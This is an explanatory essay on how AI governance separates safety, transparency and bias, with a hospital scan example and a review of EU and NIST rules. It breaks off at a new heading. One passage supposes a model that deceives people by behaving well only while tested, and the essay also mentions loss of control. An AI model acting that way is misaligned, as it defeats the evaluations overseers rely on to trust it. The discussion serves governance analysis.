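# Safety, Transparency and Bias in AI Governance: Why They Are Handled Separately and Where They Overlap

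## What safety, transparency and bias mean in AI governance

AI governance consists of the laws, technical standards, public bodies and company policies meant to steer how artificial intelligence is built and used. Three concerns come up in nearly all of it. An AI system may do serious harm (safety). People outside the company that made it may be unable to find out how it works, or even that it is in use (transparency). It may also treat some groups of people worse than others (bias). Governments and companies mostly handle these as separate problems, with different rules and tests, and often different staff. *Approaches to Understanding AI*, a panel at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, noted that researchers also came to ethics, fairness and safety from different academic backgrounds.

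Safety, transparency and bias each have several meanings, and whether it makes sense to handle them separately depends a good deal on which meanings people use. Two people can agree on the facts and still disagree about whether bias is a safety issue, because they define safety differently.

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) defines safety, transparency and bias in one document. NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the US agency for measurement and technical standards, and the framework is a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. Its chapter of definitions, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system: validity and reliability; safety; security and resilience; accountability and transparency; explainability and interpretability; privacy protection; and fairness,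 which includes controlling harmful bias. Safety, transparency and bias each have their own entry. NIST's diagram shows transparency, paired with accountability, as a vertical bar alongside the other characteristics because it bears on all of them.

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change and "Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion" from the AI Risk Management Framework. On 9 December 2026, NIST released a draft successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, in which SI stands for "super intelligence" (NIST, 2026).

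The same staff can handle safety, transparency and bias even when the three are defined separately. *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (2019), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's guidance for British public-sector projects, asked one team to pursue fairness, safety and transparency as distinct goals of the same project.

### Safety

NIST takes its definition of safety from an international standard. A system is safe if, under the conditions specified for it, it does not endanger people's lives, health or property, or the environment. The same definition could apply to a lift or a drug pump. It sets no minimum scale of harm, so injury to one patient is enough to make a system unsafe. NIST uses severity to set priorities, and says that risks of serious injury or death call for the most urgent attention and the most thorough process. It points to transport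 and healthcare as sources of safety methods, and recommends simulation, real-time monitoring and the ability to shut a system down.

Others reserve the word "safety" for much larger dangers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment whose expert advisers include nominees from more than 30 countries, covers only "emerging risks" at the frontier of general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can do many different tasks. These risks include help with biological weapons and loss of control, which the report defines as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. The report also discusses less catastrophic risks, such as fraud, job losses and over-reliance on AI tools. But it leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, all of which the previous edition covered. The *International AI Safety Report*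 (2025) listed methods for reducing bias alongside methods for understanding AI's inner workings, as ways to address the risks of general-purpose AI. The 2026 edition narrowed its scope to concentrate on questions where scientific understanding is thinnest and to complement other work on AI's broader social effects. It does not argue that the omitted topics matter less, but readers who learn about AI safety from it will not see bias treated as part of the subject.

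The broadest definition of AI safety covers any research that aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) calls this the Safety Conception. It includes work on biased hiring software as well as work on bioterrorism. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think that many researchers would endorse this definition if asked, but in practice use a narrower one, the Catastrophic Conception, under which the field deals mainly with catastrophes that future systems might cause.

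Governments have also used the wide sense. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) listed the "safety-relevant properties" that the new institute would test, which included biased outputs and systemic discrimination as well as misuse and loss of control.

Definitions of safety also differ on intent, independently of scale. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines safety as avoiding *unintended* harmful outcomes in settings where nobody is attacking the system, which leaves deliberate attacks to security. If a criminal tricks a chatbot into giving weapon-making instructions, that is plainly a safety problem on the British list but probably a security problem under this definition.

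### Transparency

NIST defines transparency as how much the people who interact with an AI system can find out about it and its outputs, whether or not they know they are dealing with one. In its most basic sense, transparency means telling people that AI is in use. A job applicant who does not know that software ranked the applications has no reason to ask how it did so.

A second sense of transparency concerns what a developer documents for regulators, customers or outside researchers. NIST's scope runs from design decisions and training data to who decided to deploy the system and when. According to the UK government, most evaluations of the most advanced systems in 2023 took place inside the companies that built them, and without such access no government or other outside party could verify the results.

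Explanations for affected people are different again. Suppose a bank's model turns down a loan, and the bank tells the applicant that it would have approved the same application with 3,000 euros less existing debt. This information gives the applicant something to dispute or act on. Researchers call providing such help algorithmic recourse. As Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out, it need not include a full explanation of the model's behaviour that an engineer could use to improve the model.

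Engineers want to know how a model works internally. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to provide this knowledge by examining a model's intermediate computations and building a causal account of how inputs become outputs. Harding and Kirk-Giannini give two reasons why watching a model's behaviour may not be enough. First, a model could deceive people by behaving well only while they are testing it. Second, on some accounts of discrimination, how an algorithm reached a decision matters as well as what it decided. This second reason makes mechanistic interpretability useful for studying bias, though researchers usually discuss it under safety.

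Terms in this area are used inconsistently, and NIST's definitions are unusual. NIST defines transparency as covering "what happened", explainability as covering "how" the system made a decision, and interpretability as covering "why", including what the output means to the user. Machine-learning researchers generally use "interpretability" to mean the study of a model's internal workings, which is closer to NIST's "how". "Explainability" more commonly means the ability to give a person an account of how a system reached a particular output.

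A developer can provide any one of these without the others. It could tell every user that they are talking to a machine but publish nothing else about the system. It could also employ a team that understands the model's internals well but shares none of its findings, which would be interpretability without transparency to outsiders.

### Bias

In statistics, bias is error that leans in one direction. A bathroom scale that reads two kilograms heavy is biased, but not against any group. NIST keeps some of this neutral sense, noting that bias is not always bad, and distinguishes three kinds by where they arise. Systemic bias is found in institutions, datasets and society at large. Computational and statistical bias often comes from samples that do not represent the population. Human-cognitive bias arises in how people interpret a system's output and fill in missing information. All three can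 occur without prejudice or discriminatory intent, so the cause is usually not a bigoted programmer.

In governance, "bias" more often means a skew that disadvantages a group of people. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) distinguishes allocative fairness (who gets the loan or the job) from representational harms (such as stereotypes) and disparities in quality of service, where a product works worse for some people. Discrimination is narrower than any of these, because it means unequal treatment or effect that the law prohibits. Speech-recognition software that works poorly for people with a regional accent is biased, but whether it discriminates in the legal sense depends on the country, what the software is for, and whether the accent is associated with a legally protected characteristic.

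People judge bias against a standard of fairness, and NIST warns that perceptions of fairness differ between cultures and applications. Removing harmful bias does not always make a system fair. For example, a system whose predictions are somewhat balanced across demographic groups may still be unusable for people with certain disabilities.

The third sense is political slant, as when a chatbot favours one party's positions. The UK government described something like this in 2023 when it noted that chatbots had promoted "skewed or radical views". A slanted model may not disadvantage any demographic group, and a test that compares error rates between men and women would not detect the slant. A demand for "unbiased AI" can therefore mean equal treatment of groups or political neutrality, and a developer could achieve either without the other.

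### How the three categories relate

A single AI problem can involve more than one of safety, transparency and bias. Safety is about how severe a harm is, while bias is about who bears it. Any harm has both a severity and a set of victims, so the same harm can be a matter of both safety and bias.

Transparency is mostly a means by which people detect or contest safety and bias problems, rather than a class of harm itself. NIST notes that a transparent system is not necessarily secure or fair, but that it is hard to determine whether an opaque one is. Harding and Kirk-Giannini allow for an exception, since one may think that people are owed an explanation of important decisions about them even where the explanation prevents no harm.

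Silva and Oduro doubt that severity is what separates safety from bias. After classifying tens of thousands of conference papers, they conclude that the line between "catastrophe" and "bias" depends on who is harmed. Some of the pattern comes from their coding rules, which assign most research on social bias to ethics instead of safety. They acknowledge this and add measures that do not depend on those labels. The data cannot establish why researchers draw the line there. But the conceptual point does not depend on the data, because a harm that falls on one group can still be severe. One of their examples is a deployed health algorithm that under-referred Black patients. Under-referral can endanger health, which is enough to meet NIST's definition of safety, but the case is best known as an example of bias.

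Given all this, the categories can meet in three ways:

- **Overlap.** One event belongs to two categories, as the under-referral of Black patients does.
- **Dependence.** One property is a means to another. A regulator who wants to know whether a hiring model is fair needs records of whom it rejected.
- **Conflict.** A measure that improves one property worsens another. A company that publishes exactly how its filter catches dangerous requests has become more transparent, and has also helped people who want to get round the filter.

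A conflict between two properties is a trade-off in the strict sense only if no available measure would improve both. NIST expects trade-offs among its characteristics, but a particular measure can also do damage because it was a poor choice when a better one was available.

### An example: a medical model that misses disease

Suppose a hospital uses a hypothetical model to read scans for signs of a disease. It runs the model on 10,000 patients from group A and 10,000 from group B. In each group, 200 patients have the disease, so the base rate, or the share of people tested who have the condition, is 2%.

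The model can make two kinds of mistake. It can flag a healthy patient, which is a false positive, or miss an ill one, which is a false negative. The false-positive rate is the share of healthy patients that the model flags, and the false-negative rate is the share of ill patients that it misses.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 200 | 200 |
| Ill patients missed (false negatives) | 20 (10%) | 60 (30%) |
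| Healthy patients | 9,800 | 9,800 |
| Healthy patients flagged (false positives) | 490 (5%) | 490 (5%) |
| Patients classified correctly | 94.9% | 94.5% |

This is a safety problem because 80 people go home with an undiagnosed disease. It is also a bias problem because 60 of those 80 belong to group B, although the disease is equally common in both groups. If the doctors see only each patient's score and the manufacturer's overall accuracy of 94.7%, it is a transparency problem too, because they have no way of noticing either problem.

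Some kinds of transparency would not help them much. If the hospital told every patient that a model had read their scan, the gap would stay hidden. A patient in group B could get an explanation of one result and learn nothing about the other 59 missed cases. Even accuracy figures for each group would look reassuring, at 94.9% and 94.5%, because healthy patients far outnumber ill ones and so dominate the average. The false-negative rate for each group would expose the gap. Interpretability research might then find the cause, perhaps that the model relies on a feature that is faint in group B's scans.

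The base rate also matters because a doctor needs it, along with the model's error rates, to judge how far to trust an alarm. In group A the model raises 670 alarms, and only 180 of them, about 27%, are for people who are ill. If 20% of patients had the disease and the model's error rates stayed the same, about 82% of alarms would be correct.

Now suppose the hospital tries to fix the problem by lowering the threshold, the score at which the model raises an alarm. Misses fall to 10 in group A and 40 in group B, while false positives double to 980 in each group. The model now misses 50 ill patients instead of 80, but it sends 980 more healthy people for follow-up tests. The gap between the two groups' false-negative rates narrows from 20 percentage points to 15, but the rate in group B rises from three times the rate in group A to four times. Whether the change reduces bias or worsens it therefore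 depends on whether fairness is judged by the difference between the two rates or by their ratio.

The developer might do better to retrain the model on more scans from group B. If that reduced the misses in that group without changing anything else, both safety and fairness would improve. The hospital's apparent trade-off between them would then have been the result of a poor choice of remedy.

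## The arguments for and against separate workstreams

The hospital in the example could give its model to one team or to three: one for missed diagnoses, one for the gap between the groups, and one for what doctors and patients can find out. If each team had its own staff, budget, tests and reporting line, the hospital would have three workstreams. It could also separate the work only partly, for instance by hiring bias specialists who report to the same manager as everyone else. Most arguments for separation support only some of these arrangements.

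### Expertise and evidence

The usual argument for separate workstreams is that the problems require different skills. Someone who can judge whether a chatbot would help a terrorist grow a pathogen probably knows little about employment discrimination. If specialists also do better work among colleagues who understand it, each problem should have its own team. The research fields also developed separately. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), AI safety initially focused on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, while AI ethics grew out of older research on how algorithms affect society. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes a complaint about ethics research that it calls the scoping argument: engineers can find it hard to turn a call for "justice" or "inclusivity" into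 a change to a model.

Different skills are a good reason to hire specialists but a weaker reason to give them separate managers and release tests, because many of the tools are the same. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that interpretability, fine-tuning on human preferences and robustness against attack are not specific to catastrophic risk, so researchers can use them on bias as well.

The problems also produce different evidence, which may call for different tests and therefore different testers. Disparities happen often enough to count, as with the hospital's 20-point gap in false-negative rates, which has a 95% confidence interval from about 12 to 28 points. Catastrophes are too rare to measure this way. If a system gets through *n* independent trials without a disaster, a tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that the disaster rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that it is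 below one in a million would take about three million realistic, disaster-free trials. Researchers therefore use indirect evidence instead. Silva and Oduro found that 37.6% of safety papers examined model internals, compared with 2.2% of ethics papers, while ethics papers were six times as likely to use evidence from deployed systems.

But this difference is between common and rare events, not between bias and safety. The hospital's 80 missed diagnoses are a safety problem, and anyone with the records can count them. Bias can be hard to measure when a group is small. Suppose the hospital saw only ten ill patients from a minority group and the model missed three. The true miss rate might be 30%, but a model with a true miss rate of 10% would miss three or more of the ten about 7% of the time.

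### Law, release decisions and secrecy

Discrimination law mostly concerns differences in how an organisation treats people, while product-safety law concerns whether a product is dangerous. Different authorities often enforce them. If each authority requires different evidence, a company needs a separate process for each. Separate processes are reasonable for the paperwork, but less so for the testing, because one fact can matter under both laws. For example, the false-negative rate in each group is relevant both to whether the hospital's model is unsafe and to whether it discriminates. Two separate teams might both measure that rate, or neither might, because each assumes the other has.

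A better argument is that organisations need different decision rules for different kinds of harm. They need a threshold that stops a release when a mistake would be irreversible. Continuous correction may be enough for harms they can measure and repair, where a fixed threshold would hold up useful products. The European Commission's scientific and ethics advisers take a similar view in the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence* (2026). They call safety and security "absolute prerequisites" and want stronger testing for deployments that are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse, while lower-risk applications may move faster.

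It is sensible to choose a rule by whether the harm can be reversed, but irreversible harm occurs in more than one category. Patients whose cancer the model missed may not get a second chance, and this applies equally to the 40 extra misses in group B. A company can also set a trigger for bias. Silva and Oduro note that the chipmaker NVIDIA's safety framework covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and requires an independent AI ethics committee to review such cases.

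The need for secrecy is another reason for a separate team. A detailed report on how a model helped with a weapon could itself help someone build one, so fewer people should see those results, whereas research on bias benefits from outside scrutiny. This doesn't justify keeping all safety work confidential, because a developer can withhold the dangerous details and still publish what it tested, what result would have stopped the release and who checked. *AI Safety* (2024) describes the danger of wider secrecy. Since safety does not by itself require transparency, a system that systematically disadvantages some of its users can pass as safe for as long as the harm stays hidden.

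### Priority for the worst harms

Some people argue that extinction risk should have its own protected programme because extinction would be worse than anything else AI could do, and resources should go to the worst dangers. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, told *Rolling Stone* in 2023 that smarter digital intelligence replacing humans was "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks, made the related point that other issues won't matter if everyone is dead. Silva and Oduro quote both as examples of views they oppose.

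The severity of an outcome matters, but so do its likelihood and how much an extra year of someone's work would reduce that likelihood. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that a combined field could still put catastrophic risks first, but only if that work would prevent the most harm. They suspect it would not, but they give no estimate, and anyone who thinks extinction fairly likely will disagree. Their reply also depends on the people who set priorities being able to compare the options well, and a committee that hears about discrimination every week but has no experience of human extinction may not be able to.

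Concern about extinction also doesn't clearly count against work on present harms. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political effects of existing AI could make other existential risks worse. The paper proposes mechanisms but doesn't estimate how likely they are, so it gives more reason to investigate the connection than to move funding.

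### Protecting one aim from another

A team with several goals may sacrifice one of them. *Too Many Things to Do* (Biber, 2009) argues that US federal agencies systematically underperform on goals that are hard to measure and conflict with more measurable ones, because success on them brings fewer rewards. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom) gives an economic analysis of a similar problem. A factory that pays workers by the piece encourages them to neglect their machines, but the problem shrinks or disappears if the factory can give maintenance to someone else. By the same reasoning, an AI company that rewards a team for fast releases should not leave fairness to that team as a side task.

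*Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018) examined a broad set of US federal agencies and found that those balancing more programmes performed worse. But according to the same study, separating conflicting missions inside an organisation can lead to neglected goals or failures of coordination. Economic theory does not settle whether to separate them either. In *Teams versus individual accountability*, Corts (2007) builds a model in which joint accountability can be the best arrangement when these problems are severe, and in which sharing a poorly measured task among several people is sometimes worthwhile.

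None of this research is about AI developers, but its most useful lesson for them may be a rule of thumb from the McCombs School of Business. *When Firms Pursue Multiple Goals, Organization Design Is Crucial* recommends integration when a single activity serves both goals. Retraining the hospital's model on more scans from group B would be such an activity. Separation makes more sense when people can do the tasks independently, such as maintaining a machine and operating it.

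Separation may also protect a programme from politics. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) suggests that researchers who stay out of disputes between safety and ethics may shield their funding from political polarisation. A programme that never mentioned diversity had less to lose from the White House's instructions to NIST. But separation only protects programmes that are still in favour. A hostile government can easily find and close a separate bias office, while bias checks inside an ordinary safety test might survive.

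### The case for joining the work

Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. One reason to agree is that, with separate teams, nobody may be responsible for how the problems interact. Suppose a safety team adds a filter that blocks harmful messages, and the filter also blocks harmless messages in a minority dialect. The safety team has met its target. The bias team tested the model before the filter was added, and the transparency team published both sets of results accurately. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that groups that divide the labour cleanly can miss issues like this and tend to reinvent each other's methods. A company could fix the filter problem without merging the teams by having the bias team test the finished product, but someone would still have to be responsible for making sure that happened.

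Separate teams may also treat the same cause twice. Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe that language models produce both hate speech and bomb instructions because of what was in their training data. This is true, but training data explains nearly everything a language model does, and a cause that general does not guarantee a shared remedy. A developer might remove most bomb instructions by deleting a few documents, whereas stereotypes are spread thinly across many ordinary ones. The argument is more convincing when the cause is specific, such as the lack of scans from group B.

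A third worry is that listing problems separately leads people to rank them. Several AI developers publish frameworks that say which capabilities would make them add safeguards or hold back a model. Silva and Oduro report that these frameworks converge on mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and that most have no trigger for discrimination. NVIDIA's and Cohere's are exceptions, and Cohere's covers discriminatory outcomes from ordinary use. Most of the frameworks therefore provide for holding back a model over a dangerous capability but not over a racial disparity, however large. Separation may not have caused this. People who share Hinton's view rank the harms deliberately, and would presumably keep doing so in a merged team, where outsiders might find the ranking harder to see.

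Finally, transparency is an odd third workstream because it is mostly a means of improving safety and reducing bias. A transparency team can only disclose what somebody has measured, such as the hospital's false-negative rates by group, which suggests building disclosure into safety and bias work. But a team with an embarrassing result has a reason to withhold it, so there is a case for giving someone independent the power to publish.

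### A scoring example

Suppose a regulator scores two AI systems from 0 to 100 on safety, transparency and fairness, where higher is better. The table shows the scores and what happens when each developer makes one change.

| | Safety | Transparency | Fairness | Average | All at least 60? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 95 | 80 | 50 | 75.0 | No |
| System A after retraining | 94 | 80 | 70 | 81.3 | Yes |
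| System B | 72 | 70 | 71 | 71.0 | Yes |
| System B with a new safety filter | 82 | 70 | 62 | 71.3 | Yes |

If the regulator uses the average score, the original System A ranks above System B because its high safety score makes up for its poor fairness score. The result also depends on weights that somebody has to choose. If fairness counts double, System A drops to 68.75, below System B's 71.

Requiring a score of at least 60 on each property would stop the original System A. This rule suits separate teams because each can enforce its own minimum. But it gives a developer no reason to improve a score that is already above 60. It also doesn't detect the harm when the new filter lowers System B's fairness score by nine points, because the system still meets every minimum and its average rises slightly.

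Retesting all three properties after every change would reveal the loss, but the regulator would then need to decide how to respond. If it rejected every change that lowered any score, it would block System B's filter, but it would also block the retraining of System A, which raises fairness by 20 points and lowers safety by one. This could prevent developers from making most changes. If each change had an independent 50% chance of lowering each score, only one change in eight would pass. Allowing a drop of two points per update would help, but a system could then lose ten points over five updates. A rule based only on changes would also miss the original System A, whose fairness score was low from the start.

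The regulator would do better to combine minimum scores with retesting and give someone the authority to accept a small loss for a large gain. Even then, it should not treat transparency as just another score, because if System B scored 20 for transparency, outsiders might be unable to check its safety and fairness scores.

### Does concern about extinction distract from present harms?

If attention and money are limited, a programme on extinction risk might grow at the expense of work on bias. A 2023 *Nature* editorial made this case, and *Big bang, low bar* quotes its claim that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

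Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, formally set out the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. Its main premise is that such talk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while advocating self-regulation, helps companies turn the discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. The other premise is that these effects, if real, distract from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues find little support for either premise. They think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and note that executives also dominated policy debates about tobacco and energy. Politicians have also acted on present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses, and California's governor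 signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

Swoboda and colleagues accept that talk of extinction could distract somewhat from present harms, and their examples don't rule out a good deal of distraction. Governments did act on present harms, but they might have done more if nobody had been talking about extinction. Uuk, one of the co-authors, also works for the Future of Life Institute, so the paper does not come from a neutral party.

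Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of the claim. They ran three preregistered survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They recruited participants through the online platform Prolific and balanced the samples for ideology and gender. Participants read five headlines with short introductory texts about either AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in one newspaper's style, so that the headlines would differ in topic but not in style. Depending on the study, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, and how much impact they would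 have.

The existential headlines made people think AI more capable of causing catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. The main evidence of a reduction came from the second study, where the rated impact of immediate harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. After a correction for multiple tests, the p-value was 0.051, just above the conventional cutoff of 0.05. The larger third study found an increase of 0.11 points, which could easily have been chance.

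This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias, but much weaker evidence about institutions. A survey respondent can rate every risk highly, while a ministry with ten posts to fill has to divide them among the risks. Years of news coverage might also have effects that five headlines do not. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly interprets the result as evidence against distraction in individuals that leaves open what happens to funding and regulatory attention.

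Later work has not closed that gap. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme for mobilising them, while jobs and children were the most effective. That makes it harder to believe that worry about extinction is displacing the public's other concerns about AI, but the study did not measure displacement. Silva and Oduro counted 318 ethics papers at leading conferences in 2020 and 1,213 in 2025, so ethics research did not shrink as safety research grew. The ethics share of papers at machine-learning and language-processing conferences did fall, to 4.2% in 2025, against 6.4% for safety, but nobody knows what the ethics share would have been if safety research had not grown.

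*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* quotes the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who says he was wrong to think that concern about one kind of AI risk distracts from another, both in individual opinion and among the coalitions that lobby governments. He thinks the safety and ethics camps have often benefited from each other's efforts despite not wanting to work together.

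The same post also makes the reverse claim, that concern about AI ethics has damaged the case for action on extinction risk. According to the post, American politicians came to associate the word "safety" with ethics campaigns they disliked, and stopped listening. That is plausible given what happened to NIST's framework, but the post offers no measurements. A commenter on the post pointed out that Hoes and Gilardi's result does not support the claim either. They found that headlines about extinction leave concern about bias intact, which does not show how headlines about bias affect concern about extinction.

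### What each argument predicts

Most of these arguments can be tested against evidence, but the argument from severity is harder to test because it depends on the probability of events that have never happened.

| Argument | What to expect if it is right |
|---|---|
| Different expertise | Safety and bias researchers use different methods and seldom need each other's results |
| Different evidence | Testers can count disparities but have to infer serious dangers indirectly |
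| Different law | Each law calls for facts that the others do not |
| Different decision rules | Developers can correct bias after release, before it does lasting damage |
| Secrecy | Publishing safety details helps attackers, and publishing bias results does not |
| Severity | Work on catastrophic risk prevents more harm than the same amount of work on bias |
| Protection from trade-offs | Organisations that merge the work neglect whichever aim is harder to measure |
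| Political survival | Safety programmes keep their budgets when governments turn against work on bias |
| Unowned interactions | Safety measures worsen bias in ways that safety tests miss |
| Shared causes | A single change often improves both safety and fairness |
| Lists become rankings | Bias carries weaker obligations than safety even when the harm is equally severe |
| Transparency as a means | Disclosure exposes problems only where someone has measured the right thing |
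| Distraction | Work on bias loses money, staff or legal backing as concern about extinction grows |
| Reverse distraction | Politicians who reject work on bias also become less willing to act on extinction risk |

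## How laws and standards divide the three

If safety, transparency and bias are handled separately because different laws govern them, each law should require facts that the others do not. The legal texts only partly support this. NIST's framework calls for organisations to weigh the three together, and the EU's AI Act often requires one measurement that serves two of them. American state laws come closest to the prediction, because most address one concern at a time. Legal texts show what a company must find out and whom it must tell, but not whether it complies.

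### NIST's framework

NIST's diagram puts validity and reliability at the base, because a system that doesn't do its job cannot be trustworthy, however fair or secure it is. A vertical bar joins transparency to accountability. NIST reasons that accountability requires transparency, and that people harmed by a wrong output often need information about the system to get redress.

The text separates the topics less neatly than the diagram does. The entry on safety recommends giving clear information to the organisations that use a system and documenting risks from evidence of past incidents, which are both transparency tasks. The entry on validity, rather than the one on bias, suggests breaking down accuracy results by segment of the data, which is how the hospital in the earlier example would find its gap in missed diagnoses. If an organisation gave each entry to a different team, some tasks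 would go to the wrong team.

NIST warns against working that way because addressing the characteristics individually "will not ensure AI system trustworthiness". The characteristics influence each other and usually involve trade-offs. NIST's examples of undesirable systems include one that is highly secure but unfair and another that is accurate but opaque. It also describes trustworthiness as only as strong as its weakest characteristics. This resembles the regulator's rule of a minimum score on every property, but NIST sets no minimums. It adds that the seven characteristics rarely all apply in every setting, so an organisation that is weak on one can decide that it matters less in its own case. Since the framework is voluntary, nobody has to accept or reject that decision.

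The trade-offs NIST describes mostly involve privacy and accuracy. Making a model easier to interpret may expose private information or reduce predictive accuracy. Privacy techniques can also make results less accurate when data are sparse, which affects decisions about fairness. If the hospital had only ten ill patients from a minority group, for example, blurring their records to protect their privacy could hide the disparity it was looking for. None of NIST's examples directly sets safety against fairness, and NIST offers no formula for resolving trade-offs. It says that analysis can show that a trade-off exists, but that the choice depends on the values at stake, and that organisations should make it transparently and be able to justify it.

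NIST's website still carries this 2023 chapter, with a notice that a revised version is in progress. Until NIST finishes the revision, managing harmful bias remains one of the seven characteristics, despite the White House's instructions about diversity.

### The EU AI Act: two routes to one set of requirements

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is binding. It aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, including the right not to suffer discrimination. It bans a few practices, imposes detailed requirements on "high-risk" systems, and has separate rules for general-purpose models. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the text after this year's changes.

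A system can become high-risk in two ways. The first is through product law, when the AI is, or is a safety component of, a regulated product that an outside body must assess before sale. The hospital's scan-reading model would probably qualify this way, as a medical device. The second is through a list of sensitive uses, which includes hiring, education, law enforcement and border management. The product route mainly concerns physical safety, while the list largely concerns rights, although it also includes critical infrastructure.

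Systems that arrive by either route face the same requirements, so the maker of a medical device has to examine its data for bias, and the maker of hiring software has to consider risks to health and safety.

The Act also rejects the common argument that bias deserves more lenient treatment because developers can correct it after release. When the European Commission, the EU's executive, considers adding a use to the list, it must assess how easily people could reverse the outcome, and harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible. This legal presumption doesn't show that every unfair decision is hard to undo, but it means that neither a wrongful rejection nor an injury counts as easily reversible. The Commission must also consider whether the harm could fall disproportionately on a particular group.

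This year's amendments narrow the product route. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July. Under it, a component performs a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Features that serve only convenience or efficiency don't count, unless their failure would endanger someone. The high-risk rules would therefore probably not cover a car music player whose voice control fails on regional accents, but they might cover an emergency-call system with the same fault.

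### What the articles require

Article 9 requires a single risk-management process covering health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider, usually the system's developer, must identify known and foreseeable risks and estimate them under both normal use and foreseeable misuse. It must update this assessment with what it learns after the system goes on sale, choose measures to address the risks, and repeat the process throughout the system's life. It must also consider whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups.

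One paragraph of Article 9 addresses interactions that no team is responsible for, such as a safety filter that blocks harmless messages in a minority dialect. Providers must give "due consideration" to how the Act's requirements affect one another when combined, and strike an appropriate balance between them. Most separate workstreams would not do this by default. But the Act leaves much to the provider's judgment. It requires the remaining risk to be "acceptable" without giving a figure, and the provider tests against metrics and thresholds that it sets beforehand. The manufacturer of the hospital's model could set a threshold for total missed diagnoses but none for the difference between groups. A regulator might object, but it would have to rely on the Act's general wording.

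Article 10, on data, contains the Act's main duty on bias. Providers must examine their training, validation and testing data for possible biases that are likely to affect people's health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. The law therefore treats bias as a possible safety problem. The hospital's shortage of scans from group B would fall under this duty both because it endangers patients and because it disadvantages a group. Article 10's weakness is that it concerns datasets, and bias that comes from a threshold, a filter or the way doctors use a score may not be visible in them. Providers have to catch such bias through the risk process in Article 9.

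Article 13 covers information for deployers, the organisations that use a system in their work. The instructions must state the system's accuracy, any foreseeable circumstances that could create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, and, "when appropriate", how well the system performs for specific groups. This is close to what the hospital's doctors needed, but whether it would have helped depends on the metric reported, because accuracy was almost equal for the two groups despite the gap in missed diagnoses. The information also goes to the hospital rather than the patient.

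Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but it also contains a rule on bias. If a system keeps learning after release, its developer must reduce the risk that biased outputs become its later training data. The rule is meant to prevent feedback loops, such as when a policing model sends more patrols to one district and then learns from the arrests those patrols make.

The Act's definition of a "serious incident" also covers both safety and bias. It includes death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It also includes breaches of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, but the definition doesn't require these breaches to be serious. Read literally, it could cover unlawful discrimination by a hiring system even if only one applicant was affected.

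Article 50 is the only part of the EU AI Act that treats transparency as a separate subject. Companies have to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system, mark AI-generated content, and disclose deepfakes. These duties apply whether or not a system is high-risk. They don't require companies to disclose how well a system works or for whom, so a chatbot that tells users it is an AI but gives women worse medical advice would still comply with Article 50.

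General-purpose models have their own chapter, which defines systemic risk to include effects on public health, safety, security and fundamental rights, but only where the risk is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The drafting of the EU's code of practice led to a dispute over whether discrimination can meet that condition. Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for these models since 2 August 2026 by demanding documents, running its own evaluations and requesting corrective measures. She argues that the Office still cannot see an important kind of evidence, because developers decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and nobody compels them to disclose these as decisions. She proposes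 a public taxonomy of such choices, which would make safety claims easier to compare without telling developers what to choose.

### Using sensitive data to find bias

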